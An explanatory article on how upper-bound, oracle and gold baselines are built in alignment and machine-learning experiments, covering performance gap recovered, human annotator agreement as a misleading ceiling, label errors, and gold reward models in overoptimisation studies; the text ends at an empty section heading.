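# Upper-bound and oracle baselines in alignment experiments: how they are built and what they hide

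## What an upper-bound baseline is and how it is used

An upper-bound baseline, which many papers call the ceiling, is a reference score in a machine-learning experiment. Researchers get it by giving a system something that the method under test lacks: correct answers to learn from, the real objective in place of an estimate, extra information, or a perfect way to choose among several outputs. They then report how close the method came to that score.

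Ceilings are common in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because people cannot always judge a model's output reliably. The usual way to align a language model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people comparing pairs of responses. Developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which response people would prefer. They then fine-tune the assistant, meaning they further train a model that has already learned from a large body of general text, until its responses score highly with the reward model. This method depends on people being able to tell a good response from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether such code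 follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition of it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. The difficulty extends to the research itself. To make a model more capable, researchers can train it, score it on a benchmark, change something and repeat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that alignment has no such loop. The signal that matters is whether a deployed model takes a harmful action against its developers' wishes, and nobody can safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. Researchers therefore use proxies and have to judge how far to trust them.

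An experiment on tasks that people cannot check would therefore produce outputs but no score. Researchers can instead choose a task with known answers, hide the answers from the method, and use them at the end for scoring. Burns and colleagues did this with 22 language datasets, a set of chess puzzles and the comparison data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. A small model stood in for a human supervisor who cannot reliably check the work, and a larger model learned from its labels. They used the correct labels only for evaluation, and they note that these labels would be missing in the real case. The answers were not completely hidden, because the team checked its methods against the correct labels while developing them. To guard against this, they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks out of development.

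In another design, known as sandwiching, a non-expert who could not do the task alone supervises a model with the help of an oversight technique, and expert supervision serves as the upper bound. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between the alignment reached under non-expert and expert supervision.

These experiments share a few terms. The ground truth is the set of labels that an experiment treats as correct, whether or not they are. The floor is the score of the weak or unaided system, from which improvement is measured. The ceiling is the score of the reference system, which has better supervision, information or selection. The attainable maximum is the best score that any method could reach on the task. Headroom is the distance between a method's score and the attainable maximum. Because that maximum is usually unknown,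 papers often use the distance to the ceiling as an estimate of headroom, and most misreadings of these experiments start from that substitution.

### Where the words come from

The terms "upper bound" and "lower bound" are older than alignment research. Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, wanted to know how well a program could do at deciding which meaning of a word such as "crane" a sentence intends. Their lower bound was the accuracy of a program that ignores context and always picks the most common meaning, which was about 75% on ambiguous words. Their upper bound was the rate at which human judges agree with one another. That rate was 68% in an earlier experiment by Julia Jorgensen, which put the upper bound below the lower one. So they switched to an easier task, judging whether two uses of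 a word share a meaning, and the judges agreed 96.8% of the time. They said they switched because they needed enough distance between the bounds to see any difference between programs.

"Gold" comes from "gold standard", a dataset of correct answers. *Gold Standard Datasets for Evaluating Word Sense Disambiguation Programs* (Kilgarriff, 1998) set out a procedure for making sure that such a dataset is not "fool's gold". There was reason for concern, since two projects had labelled some of the same text with meanings from the same dictionary, and their labels matched only 57% of the time. The word is still used in alignment experiments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) calls training on the benchmark's own labels "golden supervision", and a gold reward model stands in for true human preference in a simulated experiment.

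The term "oracle" has a narrower origin in speech recognition, where a recogniser can save a list of candidate transcripts for a later stage to choose from. *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Natural Language Modeling* defines the "oracle" word error rate as the error rate of the saved candidate with the fewest errors. Reliably picking that candidate requires the correct transcript. *LT-LM* (2021) treats that candidate as the output of an ideal second stage and trains a model to find it. Other speech researchers use the word differently. In *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019), the oracle is a model trained on correct transcripts, while the method under test is trained on machine-generated ones. In general, an oracle is any component with information that would be missing in real use, so readers can't tell from the word alone how an upper bound was built.

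"Topline" and "skyline" are plays on "baseline". In *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2019*, Dunbar, Algayres and colleagues (2019) ran a contest to build speech synthesis without any text, and supplied a topline system trained on correct transcriptions. A benchmark can have several toplines. *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* (2020) lists three, one of which was trained on about 3,000 times as much text as the transcripts used to train the other two. *Few-Label Multimodal Modeling of SNP Variants and ECG Phenotypes* (2025), a study of heart-disease risk, calls its fully labelled condition the skyline.

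### Four ways to make a ceiling

The most common way to build an upper bound in alignment work is to take the model that was trained on flawed labels and fine-tune a fresh copy of it on the ground truth. The rest of the training run is still imperfect, and the ground truth may contain errors. *skweak* (2021), a toolkit that produces training labels from hand-written rules, reports two "upper bounds" on one Norwegian sentiment test, both trained on the gold labels. A simple classifier that counts short word sequences scored 55.2 out of 100, and a pretrained neural model scored 68.5.

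Practical limits can make an upper-bound baseline much weaker. The oracle in *Semi-supervised Sequence-to-sequence ASR using Unpaired Speech and Text* (2019) got 16.4% of words wrong. This was worse than a baseline the same team had published earlier, because the team had to change the architecture to fit two models into the memory of its processors. Dunbar and colleagues' topline did worse than standard acoustic features that involve no learning. On a test of telling similar speech sounds apart, its transcription of the English data had an error rate of 29.85%, compared with 25.01% for the acoustic features. They attributed this to using a fairly simple supervised model.

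A ceiling can also come from training on the true reward. In a simulated experiment, the researcher chooses a scoring rule, often a gold reward model, to serve as the true reward. The researcher trains a proxy reward model on labels from this rule, then trains the assistant against the proxy. For the ceiling, the researcher trains a second copy of the assistant directly against the true reward. This removes label errors by construction, but the number of steps, the learning rate and the limits on drift from the starting model still constrain reinforcement learning, so the run may stop well short of the highest reward available. The true reward is also itself a model or a formula, so a response can get the top score and still displease a person.

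Another way to build an upper bound is to provide more information. For example, a judge who has read a whole document serves as the ceiling for a judge who has only heard others argue about it. The weakness of this method is that a judge or system may not use the extra information. Switchboard, a well-known speech recognition test made of recorded telephone calls, shows this. Its official rules give research systems the start and end times of each utterance in the reference transcript, which no recogniser would have in practice. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, ran commercial systems with and without this help. Google's error rate fell from 6.42% to 5.09%, while an older IBM model's went from 9.67% to 9.66%. Someone who had tested only the IBM model might have concluded that the information was worthless.

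The last construction is perfect selection, which is the oracle in its original sense. A model produces k answers to each problem, and the experimenter counts the problem as solved if at least one is correct. The share of problems solved is called coverage, or pass@k. It is an exact limit on what any selector could achieve with those k answers, but it is a poor guide to other answers. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) explains that even a perfect checker cannot return a correct answer that the model is too unlikely to produce within the budget. The ceiling therefore depends on the budget. One open speech recogniser that Faria and colleagues tested had an error rate of 5.94% with its own first choice. A perfect selector would have reduced that to 4.61% with two candidates per utterance, 2.70% with ten and 1.09% with a thousand. When they kept far more alternatives for each phrase and added 28 words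 missing from the system's vocabulary, the perfect selector's error rate fell to 0.18%.

Flaws in the test set affect all four constructions. An IBM research system had the best published error rate on Switchboard, 4.3%. Faria and colleagues had a linguist correct the reference transcripts, undid a script that had wrongly expanded every contraction, and relaxed some scoring rules. The same output then scored 2.3%, so nearly half of the recorded error had come from the references and the scoring. A ceiling measured against the old transcripts would have included the same kind of error, which would have looked like a limit on speech recognition.

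### Performance gap recovered

The standard way to place a method between floor and ceiling is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues define as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

A method that matches the floor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. A method scores below 0 if it does worse than the floor and above 1 if it beats the ceiling. Some years earlier, *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition* reported a similar measure called the "WER recovery rate" (WER stands for word error rate), which is the share of the gap between baseline and oracle that machine-made transcripts could close.

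Suppose the floor is 60% accuracy, the method scores 75% and the ceiling scores 80%. The method has gained 15 points out of a possible 20, so its PGR is 0.75. If the attainable maximum is 90%, but nobody in the experiment knows this, the method has covered only half the distance, 15 points out of 30. If the experimenters instead stopped training the ceiling model too early and measured its accuracy at 76%, the same 75% score would give the method a PGR of 15/16, or about 0.94.

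The relation between the reported figure and the one a reader would like to have is exact:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{floor}}{\text{maximum} - \text{floor}} \times \frac{\text{maximum} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The first factor is the share of the attainable distance that the method covered, 0.5 in the example. The second is a multiplier that depends only on how good the ceiling is. It is 1.5 for the 80% ceiling and 1.875 for the undertrained one. A weak ceiling inflates every method's score, and a reader who sees only the PGR cannot divide the multiplier out.

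*skweak* shows the same effect on real data. Always guessing the most common class scores 22.4, and an off-the-shelf sentiment word list called SoCal scores 46.1. The word list closes 72% of the gap to the simple classifier but 51% of the gap to the neural model, and the same table labels both reference systems "upper bound". Some researchers do warn readers that the reference score affects the result. When *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition* compared its results with earlier work, one oracle score was available only without the language model that helps a recogniser choose likely word sequences, so the paper marked the resulting recovery rate as an upper estimate.

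The ratio is also uninformative when the floor and ceiling are nearly equal. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the weak-to-strong experiments on open models, dropped four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1. On those datasets, the ratio would have divided one tiny difference by another.

### Three uses of a ceiling

The least demanding use of a ceiling is to check that a task is learnable. If a method scores no better than the floor, the method may have failed, or the model may have nothing more to learn from the task. A ceiling of 80% above a floor of 60% rules out the second explanation, because it shows that the model can reach 80% with good labels. Even a badly tuned ceiling is enough for this check if it is above the floor. If there is no gap, the model may have nothing more to learn, or the ceiling's training run may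 have failed. Experimenters often look for a wide gap before they start. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which used AI agents to try to raise the PGR, chose its pair of models partly because the gap between them was substantial.

On a single task with one floor and one ceiling, PGR ranks methods in the same order as their raw scores, so a poor ceiling doesn't affect the ranking. A poor ceiling can change the ranking when PGR is averaged over several tasks, because a narrow gap between floor and ceiling gives a task extra weight, even if nobody intended it. Suppose two tasks both have a floor of 60, and their ceilings are 80 and 64. Method A scores 75 and 61, for PGRs of 0.75 and 0.25 and an average of 0.5. Method B scores 70 and 63, for PGRs of 0.5 and 0.75 and a higher average of 0.625. If better tuning had raised the second ceiling from 64 to 70, A would have averaged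 0.425 and B 0.40, reversing the ranking.

Using an upper-bound baseline to estimate headroom requires by far the strongest assumptions. The baseline's performance has to be close to the attainable maximum, which requires sound labels, a well-tuned training run, a test set that can register further improvement, and no better way of using the same model. Papers seldom establish all of this. *Few-Label Multimodal Modeling of SNP Variants and ECG Phenotypes* found that full labels gave marginally better results than 350 labels, and interpreted this as "confirming its role as an upper bound on achievable performance". The comparison shows that more labels helped a little in that set-up, but not whether another model or training method would have done much better than either.

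Researchers draw the same inference from human scores. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured people on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, to find out how much headroom remained. People averaged 87.1 and the best system 83.9, so Nangia and Bowman judged the headroom "quite limited". Yet the people were non-experts who had learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, and the paper rightly calls its estimate of human performance conservative. A low estimate makes headroom look smaller than it is. Systems soon passed the level of non-expert humans, and in *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) again took this to suggest limited headroom and built a harder benchmark. A system that passes the human score shows that this score was not the maximum, though a harder benchmark may well have been the right response. SuperGLUE's human scores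 had a similar origin. For six of its ten tasks, they came from crowdworkers who had practised on 30 examples per task, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023).

One page can present the ceiling both as the score of a particular trained model and as the maximum the strong model could reach. Anthropic writes that a PGR of 1 stands for "the best performance the strong model could possibly deliver", then, in a caption under a graph further down, describes a score of 1.0 as fully matching a model trained on ground-truth labels. The caption is correct however well or badly that model was trained, but the earlier description is correct only if no other training would have made the strong model perform better.

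## Human labels as the limit on measured accuracy

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of responses that people have already compared. The model scores both responses and is correct if it gives the preferred one the higher score, so guessing earns 50%. The same test works for AI judges, which are language models prompted to compare or grade responses. People often disagree about which response is better, and many papers treat the rate at which annotators agree as the highest accuracy a model could reach. Gale and colleagues used agreement this way for word meanings in 1992, and *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed it as an approximate upper bound for programs that classify tweets. More recently, *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, compares an automatic efficiency score with a "human-human ceiling" based on two annotators and 23 pairs.

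*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between experts to estimate how much its model could still improve. The model writes grading criteria for long research reports, and those criteria picked the report that experts preferred 65.68% of the time. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this figure a "practical upper bound" and concludes that most of the remaining error came from ambiguous pairs of reports, with little due to the model's limits. But agreement between annotators is not an upper bound on accuracy. On the assumptions worked through below, the best possible score on this test is between 71% and 92%, so the model may have had anywhere from about 6 to 26 points left to gain.

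### Published agreement rates

The best-known figures come from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 labellers, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The labellers whose work went into training agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not been screened agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI also divided its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models agreed with labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and with those in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. If 72.6% were the ceiling, the reward models would have had almost no room to improve.

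Anthropic reported a lower figure than OpenAI, with its researchers agreeing with crowdworkers about 63% of the time on about 320 comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Anthropic selected the workers by spot-checking their writing, without checking how well their labels agreed, and it left out comparisons where the worker had only the weakest preference. Its figure measures agreement between two groups, while OpenAI's figures measure agreement within a group.

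Agreement rates also depend on the number of possible labels. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, three annotators chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39% of the items, and two of the three agreed on another 53%, so any two annotators agreed 57% of the time on average. This is further above chance than Anthropic's 63%, because random choice gives 25% agreement with four labels and 50% with two.

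Agreement can also change while the task stays the same. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training safer models, researchers and annotators had different ideas of what made a response harmless. They revised the criteria and talked almost daily, and agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports and agreed 63% of the time at first, then about 85% after discussion. The benchmark had already excluded pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100, so the annotators were judging only close calls. In both projects, a limit based on the first figure would soon have needed revision. The later figures are also problematic, because people who have discussed a case no longer judge it independently.

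### What random errors do to a score

Suppose that each label is wrong with probability *e*, regardless of the pair and of the model's answer. A model with true accuracy *a* gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e).$$

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 75% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, so the label errors halve the difference between them from ten points to five. A model that guesses at random still scores 50%.

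The same formula gives the agreement between two annotators, since the second annotator is just another judge with accuracy 1 − *e*:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

If two annotators each err independently 15% of the time, they agree with each other 74.5% of the time, while a perfect judge agrees with either of them 85% of the time. The annotators' agreement is lower because either one's mistakes can cause a mismatch. By this arithmetic, a model scores above the agreement rate as soon as it is more accurate than a single annotator.

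| Error rate of each annotator | Two annotators agree | Perfect judge matches one annotator | Judge that is right 90% of the time matches one annotator | Perfect judge matches the majority of three annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 95% | 86% | 99.3% |
| 15% | 74.5% | 85% | 78% | 93.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 75% | 70% | 84.4% |

On these assumptions, OpenAI's 72.6% agreement implies that each labeller erred about 16% of the time. The ceiling on measured accuracy would then be about 84%, and a reward model that measured 72.4% would really be right about 83% of the time. That would make it about as accurate as one labeller, though its measured accuracy could still rise by 11 points. The assumption of independent errors may well be wrong, but the agreement rate alone gives no reason to prefer the more pessimistic reading.

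*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to test whether a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labelled examples at random, with probabilities that depended on a single variable. Each labelled half of a training set of 1,000 examples, and both labelled a test set of 100. A simple statistical model trained on their combined labels had an average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.67 against the annotators' test labels. The annotators scored only 0.58 against each other. The model could average over hundreds of noisy labels and then apply the same rule every time, which neither annotator did. It often still scored higher when the annotators had different thresholds for saying yes. It scored lower when the researchers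 hid a second variable that the annotators relied on heavily, so a model that lacks information people use may fall short of their agreement.

Real systems have also exceeded the supposed limit. Richie and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 20 such systems in six papers. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated how well AI assistants supported their users' control over decisions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.583 against the average human rating, while individual workers scored 0.320 against the average of the other workers.

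Mistaking the rate at which human annotators agree for the limit on measured accuracy can be expensive. Richie and colleagues describe a team that built SimLex-999, a new set of human judgements about word similarity, because models had reached the agreement rate on the older sets. If that rate was never the limit, the team could have kept using the older sets to measure progress and would have had less reason to pay for new labels.

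### Noise in the gap recovered

Random errors in the test labels do not bias the performance gap recovered (PGR) if they affect the floor, the method and the ceiling equally. If a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, each measured score is *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × the true score. Subtracting one score from another cancels the added *e*, and dividing one difference by another cancels the factor 1 − 2*e*. In the earlier example, the floor was 60%, the method 75% and the ceiling 80%. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the measured scores are 55%, 62.5% and 65%, and the PGR is still 0.75.

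However, the gap between floor and ceiling has shrunk from 20 points to 10, while the random variation from the limited number of test pairs has not shrunk. The experimenter now needs at least four times as many pairs to measure the PGR as precisely. A ceiling near 70%, such as the one Burns and colleagues measured for reward modelling, could reflect noisy test labels as well as a hard task, but a reader who looks only at the raw scores may think the task is nearly hopeless.

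Errors in the training labels do not cancel in this way, because they can weaken the ceiling model and so inflate every method's PGR.

### Errors that a model can learn

Annotators also make mistakes in a consistent direction. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Its reward model showed a related weakness on a separate set of comparisons, where it made three confident errors. Each time, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer with misleading content above an honest admission of ignorance. The workers' preferences may have caused this, but Anthropic suggested another explanation for the worst error. Its researchers had written the misleading answer, and the reward model had trained only on text written by models.

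A model can learn annotators' consistent biases, such as a preference for longer or more confident responses, but it can't learn to predict their random errors. Suppose annotators label 80 of 100 pairs correctly and, on the other 20, always prefer a longer but worse response. A judge that is always right scores 80 against these labels. A model trained on the same annotators' labels can learn to favour length in those 20 cases and score 100, although it is right only 80% of the time. If the experimenter uses this model as the ceiling and the floor is 60, the perfect judge has a PGR of 0.5, while a method that copies the annotators' mistake has a PGR of 1. More data and better tuning make this worse because they help the ceiling model reproduce the mistake more exactly.

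The reward models in OpenAI's five-group experiment may have learned some preferences peculiar to their labellers, since they did 2.8 points better on the labellers they had trained on than on new ones. A stronger effect of this kind can raise a model's score above the rate at which raters agree with each other. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes a set of brain recordings whose labels came from a single team of raters. Models could learn that team's judgement, so the usual rate of agreement between experts did not limit their scores. A high score on such a test shows how well a model predicts those raters, who may themselves be wrong.

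One remedy is to test directly for a suspected bias. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model detects small changes in content and whether differences in style skew its scores.

### How recent reward-model benchmarks get their labels

Some benchmark designers have moved away from human preference and towards questions with checkable answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, did so partly because preference labels are subjective. For most of their 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The source of the labels varies by domain:

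- **Precise instructions:** programs check whether a response obeyed a constraint, such as avoiding a certain letter.
- **Mathematics:** a majority vote gives a provisional answer, and a person then verifies every item.
- **Factuality:** two language models judge each response separately, and the team assigns a label only if they agree.
- **Safety:** GPT-4o applies written rubrics, and a person verifies every example.
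- **Focus:** a model answers a slightly altered prompt to produce an off-topic response. The team checked this method without checking each item.
- **Ties:** the team wrote questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checked them by hand.

The best reward model in the paper averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on focus and 66.3% on precise instructions. Because programs checked whether responses followed the instructions, label errors probably don't explain most of the shortfall on precise instructions, and reward models can probably still improve there. The factuality labels are harder to interpret. Two language models can make the same mistake, which checking for agreement would miss, and dropping the cases where they disagree probably makes the test easier than the questions people ask.

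Other benchmarks depend more heavily on AI judges. The labels in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) come from a language model's assessments of legal answers. When the team repeated the procedure with other judges, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same preferred answer and only 1.2% reversed. This agreement is good evidence that the labels do not depend on one judge's quirks, but it cannot reveal a bias that all the judges share. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, AI judges also produced the labels, and human annotators then checked them. Its designers acknowledged that testing language models on such labels could be circular, but pointed out that only one of the 19 models they tested had helped with the scoring.

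*DualEval* (2026) scored two reward models against people's choices between responses, leaving out ties. The better model predicted 87.5% of the votes on 120 mathematics pairs and 73.9% on 195 coding pairs. Allowing for the small sample, the maximum attainable accuracy on the mathematics votes must be at least about 87.5%, well above the 71–73% that a reader might assume from other studies. The lower coding score alone doesn't show whether those votes were noisier or the model was worse at coding.

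Even with perfect labels, accuracy is only a rough guide to how useful a reward model will be in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on their benchmark produced assistants of similar quality, as long as the reward model and the assistant shared a lineage. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used a gold reward model and found that reward models of similar accuracy could produce assistants of quite different quality. The last few points of accuracy below a ceiling may therefore matter a great deal in training or hardly at all.

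### Audits of answer keys

Tests with definite answers have label errors too. Language models now score above 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released an audit of MMLU's answer key, described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases.

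Correcting those 61 keys would add about 1.1 points to the score of a model that gave the shared answer every time. That is a small change for a weak model, but it would remove nearly a quarter of the recorded errors for a model that scores 95%. The true number of wrong keys may be higher, because a wrong key goes unnoticed when the models give the same wrong answer.

Errors in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, matter more as models improve. On questions with open answers, a wrong response seldom matches a wrong key, so key errors remove credit for correct answers and add almost none for incorrect ones. Measured accuracy is therefore roughly *a*(1 − *w*), where *a* is true accuracy and *w* is the share of wrong keys. If a tenth of the keys were wrong, a model that was right 8% of the time would lose less than one point, and a model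 that was right 80% of the time would lose eight. The best score in Phan, Gatti and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was 8%. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba have since checked the exam's questions and published a corrected version in *HLE-Verified* (2026). The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, issued their own refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. Comparing this score with the 74.2% doesn't show the effect of the corrections, because the scores belong to different models and the smaller set may be easier or harder than the original for reasons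 unrelated to its answer key. To isolate the effect, an evaluator has to rescore the same outputs on the same questions, as Faria and colleagues did with the corrected Switchboard transcripts.

### When there is no single correct label

An audit assumes that every question has a right answer. Plank (2022) objects in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that researchers often treat genuine variation between people as noise. One person may want a short reply and another every caveat, and neither has made a mistake. On this view, the pair of replies has no single "correct" label, so the error rate *e* in the formulas above has no clear meaning.

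Asking the same person to label the same item twice helps separate random slips from stable differences between people. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that annotators sometimes contradict themselves on all four language tasks it examined, and that researchers in the field rarely report such checks. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* did report them, and found that people agreed with themselves more often than with one another on every dataset except one, which contained many poor-quality labels. If all disagreement came from random slips, the two rates would be about the same, so some of it must come from stable differences. Subject matter also affects agreement. Lv and colleagues' experts agreed more about reports on law than about reports on the arts.

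A test still has an attainable maximum when there is no correct label. For a given pair of responses, let *p* be the share of people who prefer the first one. A judge does best by picking the more popular response, which matches a randomly chosen person with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). Two randomly chosen people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If 80% of people prefer one response, the best judge matches a random person 80% of the time, while two people agree only 68% of the time. Agreement between people is thus a lower limit on the attainable maximum, whether they disagree by mistake or by taste. The two are equal only if people are unanimous or evenly split on every pair.

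This explains the range for Lv and colleagues' test. Each of their labels was the majority vote of three experts. At one extreme, expert opinion is evenly split on 57% of the pairs and unanimous on the rest. Nobody could predict the vote on the split pairs better than chance, so the best possible score is 71.4%, as the team assumed. At the other extreme, experts split about 83 to 17 on every pair. Any two experts would still agree 71.4% of the time, but a majority of three would favour the more popular report 92% of the time, so a good enough judge could score 92%. Their model had covered 73% of the distance from 50%, the score for guessing, to the best possible score in the first case and 37% in the second.

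Three votes per pair are too few to tell which case is closer to the truth. When opinion is evenly split, three votes still come out 2–1 or 3–0, and the winning side's share averages 75%, so the pair looks far more predictable than it is. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured this effect on a dataset of emotions in text with about 3.4 annotators per item. Estimates of the share of one classifier's error that no model could have removed ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible score. The only claim that held up under all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the error was irreducible.

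Inoshita also separates three targets that papers tend to confuse: the label of one random annotator, the majority label, and the whole distribution of labels. Each has its own best possible score. A judge that predicts an 80–20 split when people divide 80–20 gets the best possible score against the distribution, but its top choice will still differ from the label of one annotator in five.

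## Gold reward models that stand in for human judgement

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, especially when researchers want to track the quality of a model's responses throughout training, because each measurement needs new labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by using a large reward model in place of human labelers. Many later experiments follow their design.

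When developers train an assistant against a learned reward model, the assistant's score usually keeps rising, but past some point people start to like its responses less. This effect, called overoptimisation, is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Researchers had often noticed the effect and wanted to measure it, but fitting a curve to it takes many measurements of small differences, and paying people for all of them would have been very expensive.

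### From human comparisons to a gold curve

The experiment has five steps:

1. Train a large reward model on human comparisons and treat it as the gold model. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project.
2. Sample pairs of responses to the same prompt from the policy, which is the assistant under optimisation. The gold model scores both, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred. The team made 100,000 of these comparisons and kept a tenth of them for testing.
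3. Train smaller proxy reward models on the comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team left out two even smaller ones that did little better than guessing.
4. Optimise the policy against one of the proxies.
5. Score the optimised policy's responses with the gold model, and plot the score against the amount of optimisation.

The team optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n*, the policy generates *n* responses to a prompt and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. Unlike the perfect selector behind pass@k, the proxy can select a poor response. In reinforcement learning, the PPO algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy so that its responses get higher proxy scores. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. Gold scores are in standard deviations, with the starting policy's average set to zero.

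### Where the curve peaks

The horizontal axis of the graphs shows how far optimisation has moved the policy. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the optimised policy writes response *y*, and π₀(*y*) the probability that the starting policy writes it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of the two, taken over the optimised policy's own responses:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

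The KL divergence is zero when the optimised and starting policies are identical, and it grows as the optimised policy concentrates on responses that the starting policy rarely produced. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-*n*, the team computed it as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so 1,000 samples correspond to about 5.9 nats and 60,000 samples to about 10.

With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score fitted these two curves:

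$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the best-of-*n* curve, α gives the initial slope, and β determines how soon the curve bends down. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000 and found that it predicted the results well. They doubt that the reinforcement-learning formula holds near *d* = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

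The best-of-*n* curve peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero:

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the score peaks. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The gold score there is one standard deviation above the start. It returns to zero at *d* = 4, or 16 nats. Reaching that distance by sampling would take about 24 million responses per prompt, so a best-of-*n* experiment would show only the beginning of the fall. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β*d*.

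Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach a similar score, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

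### What the gold score leaves out

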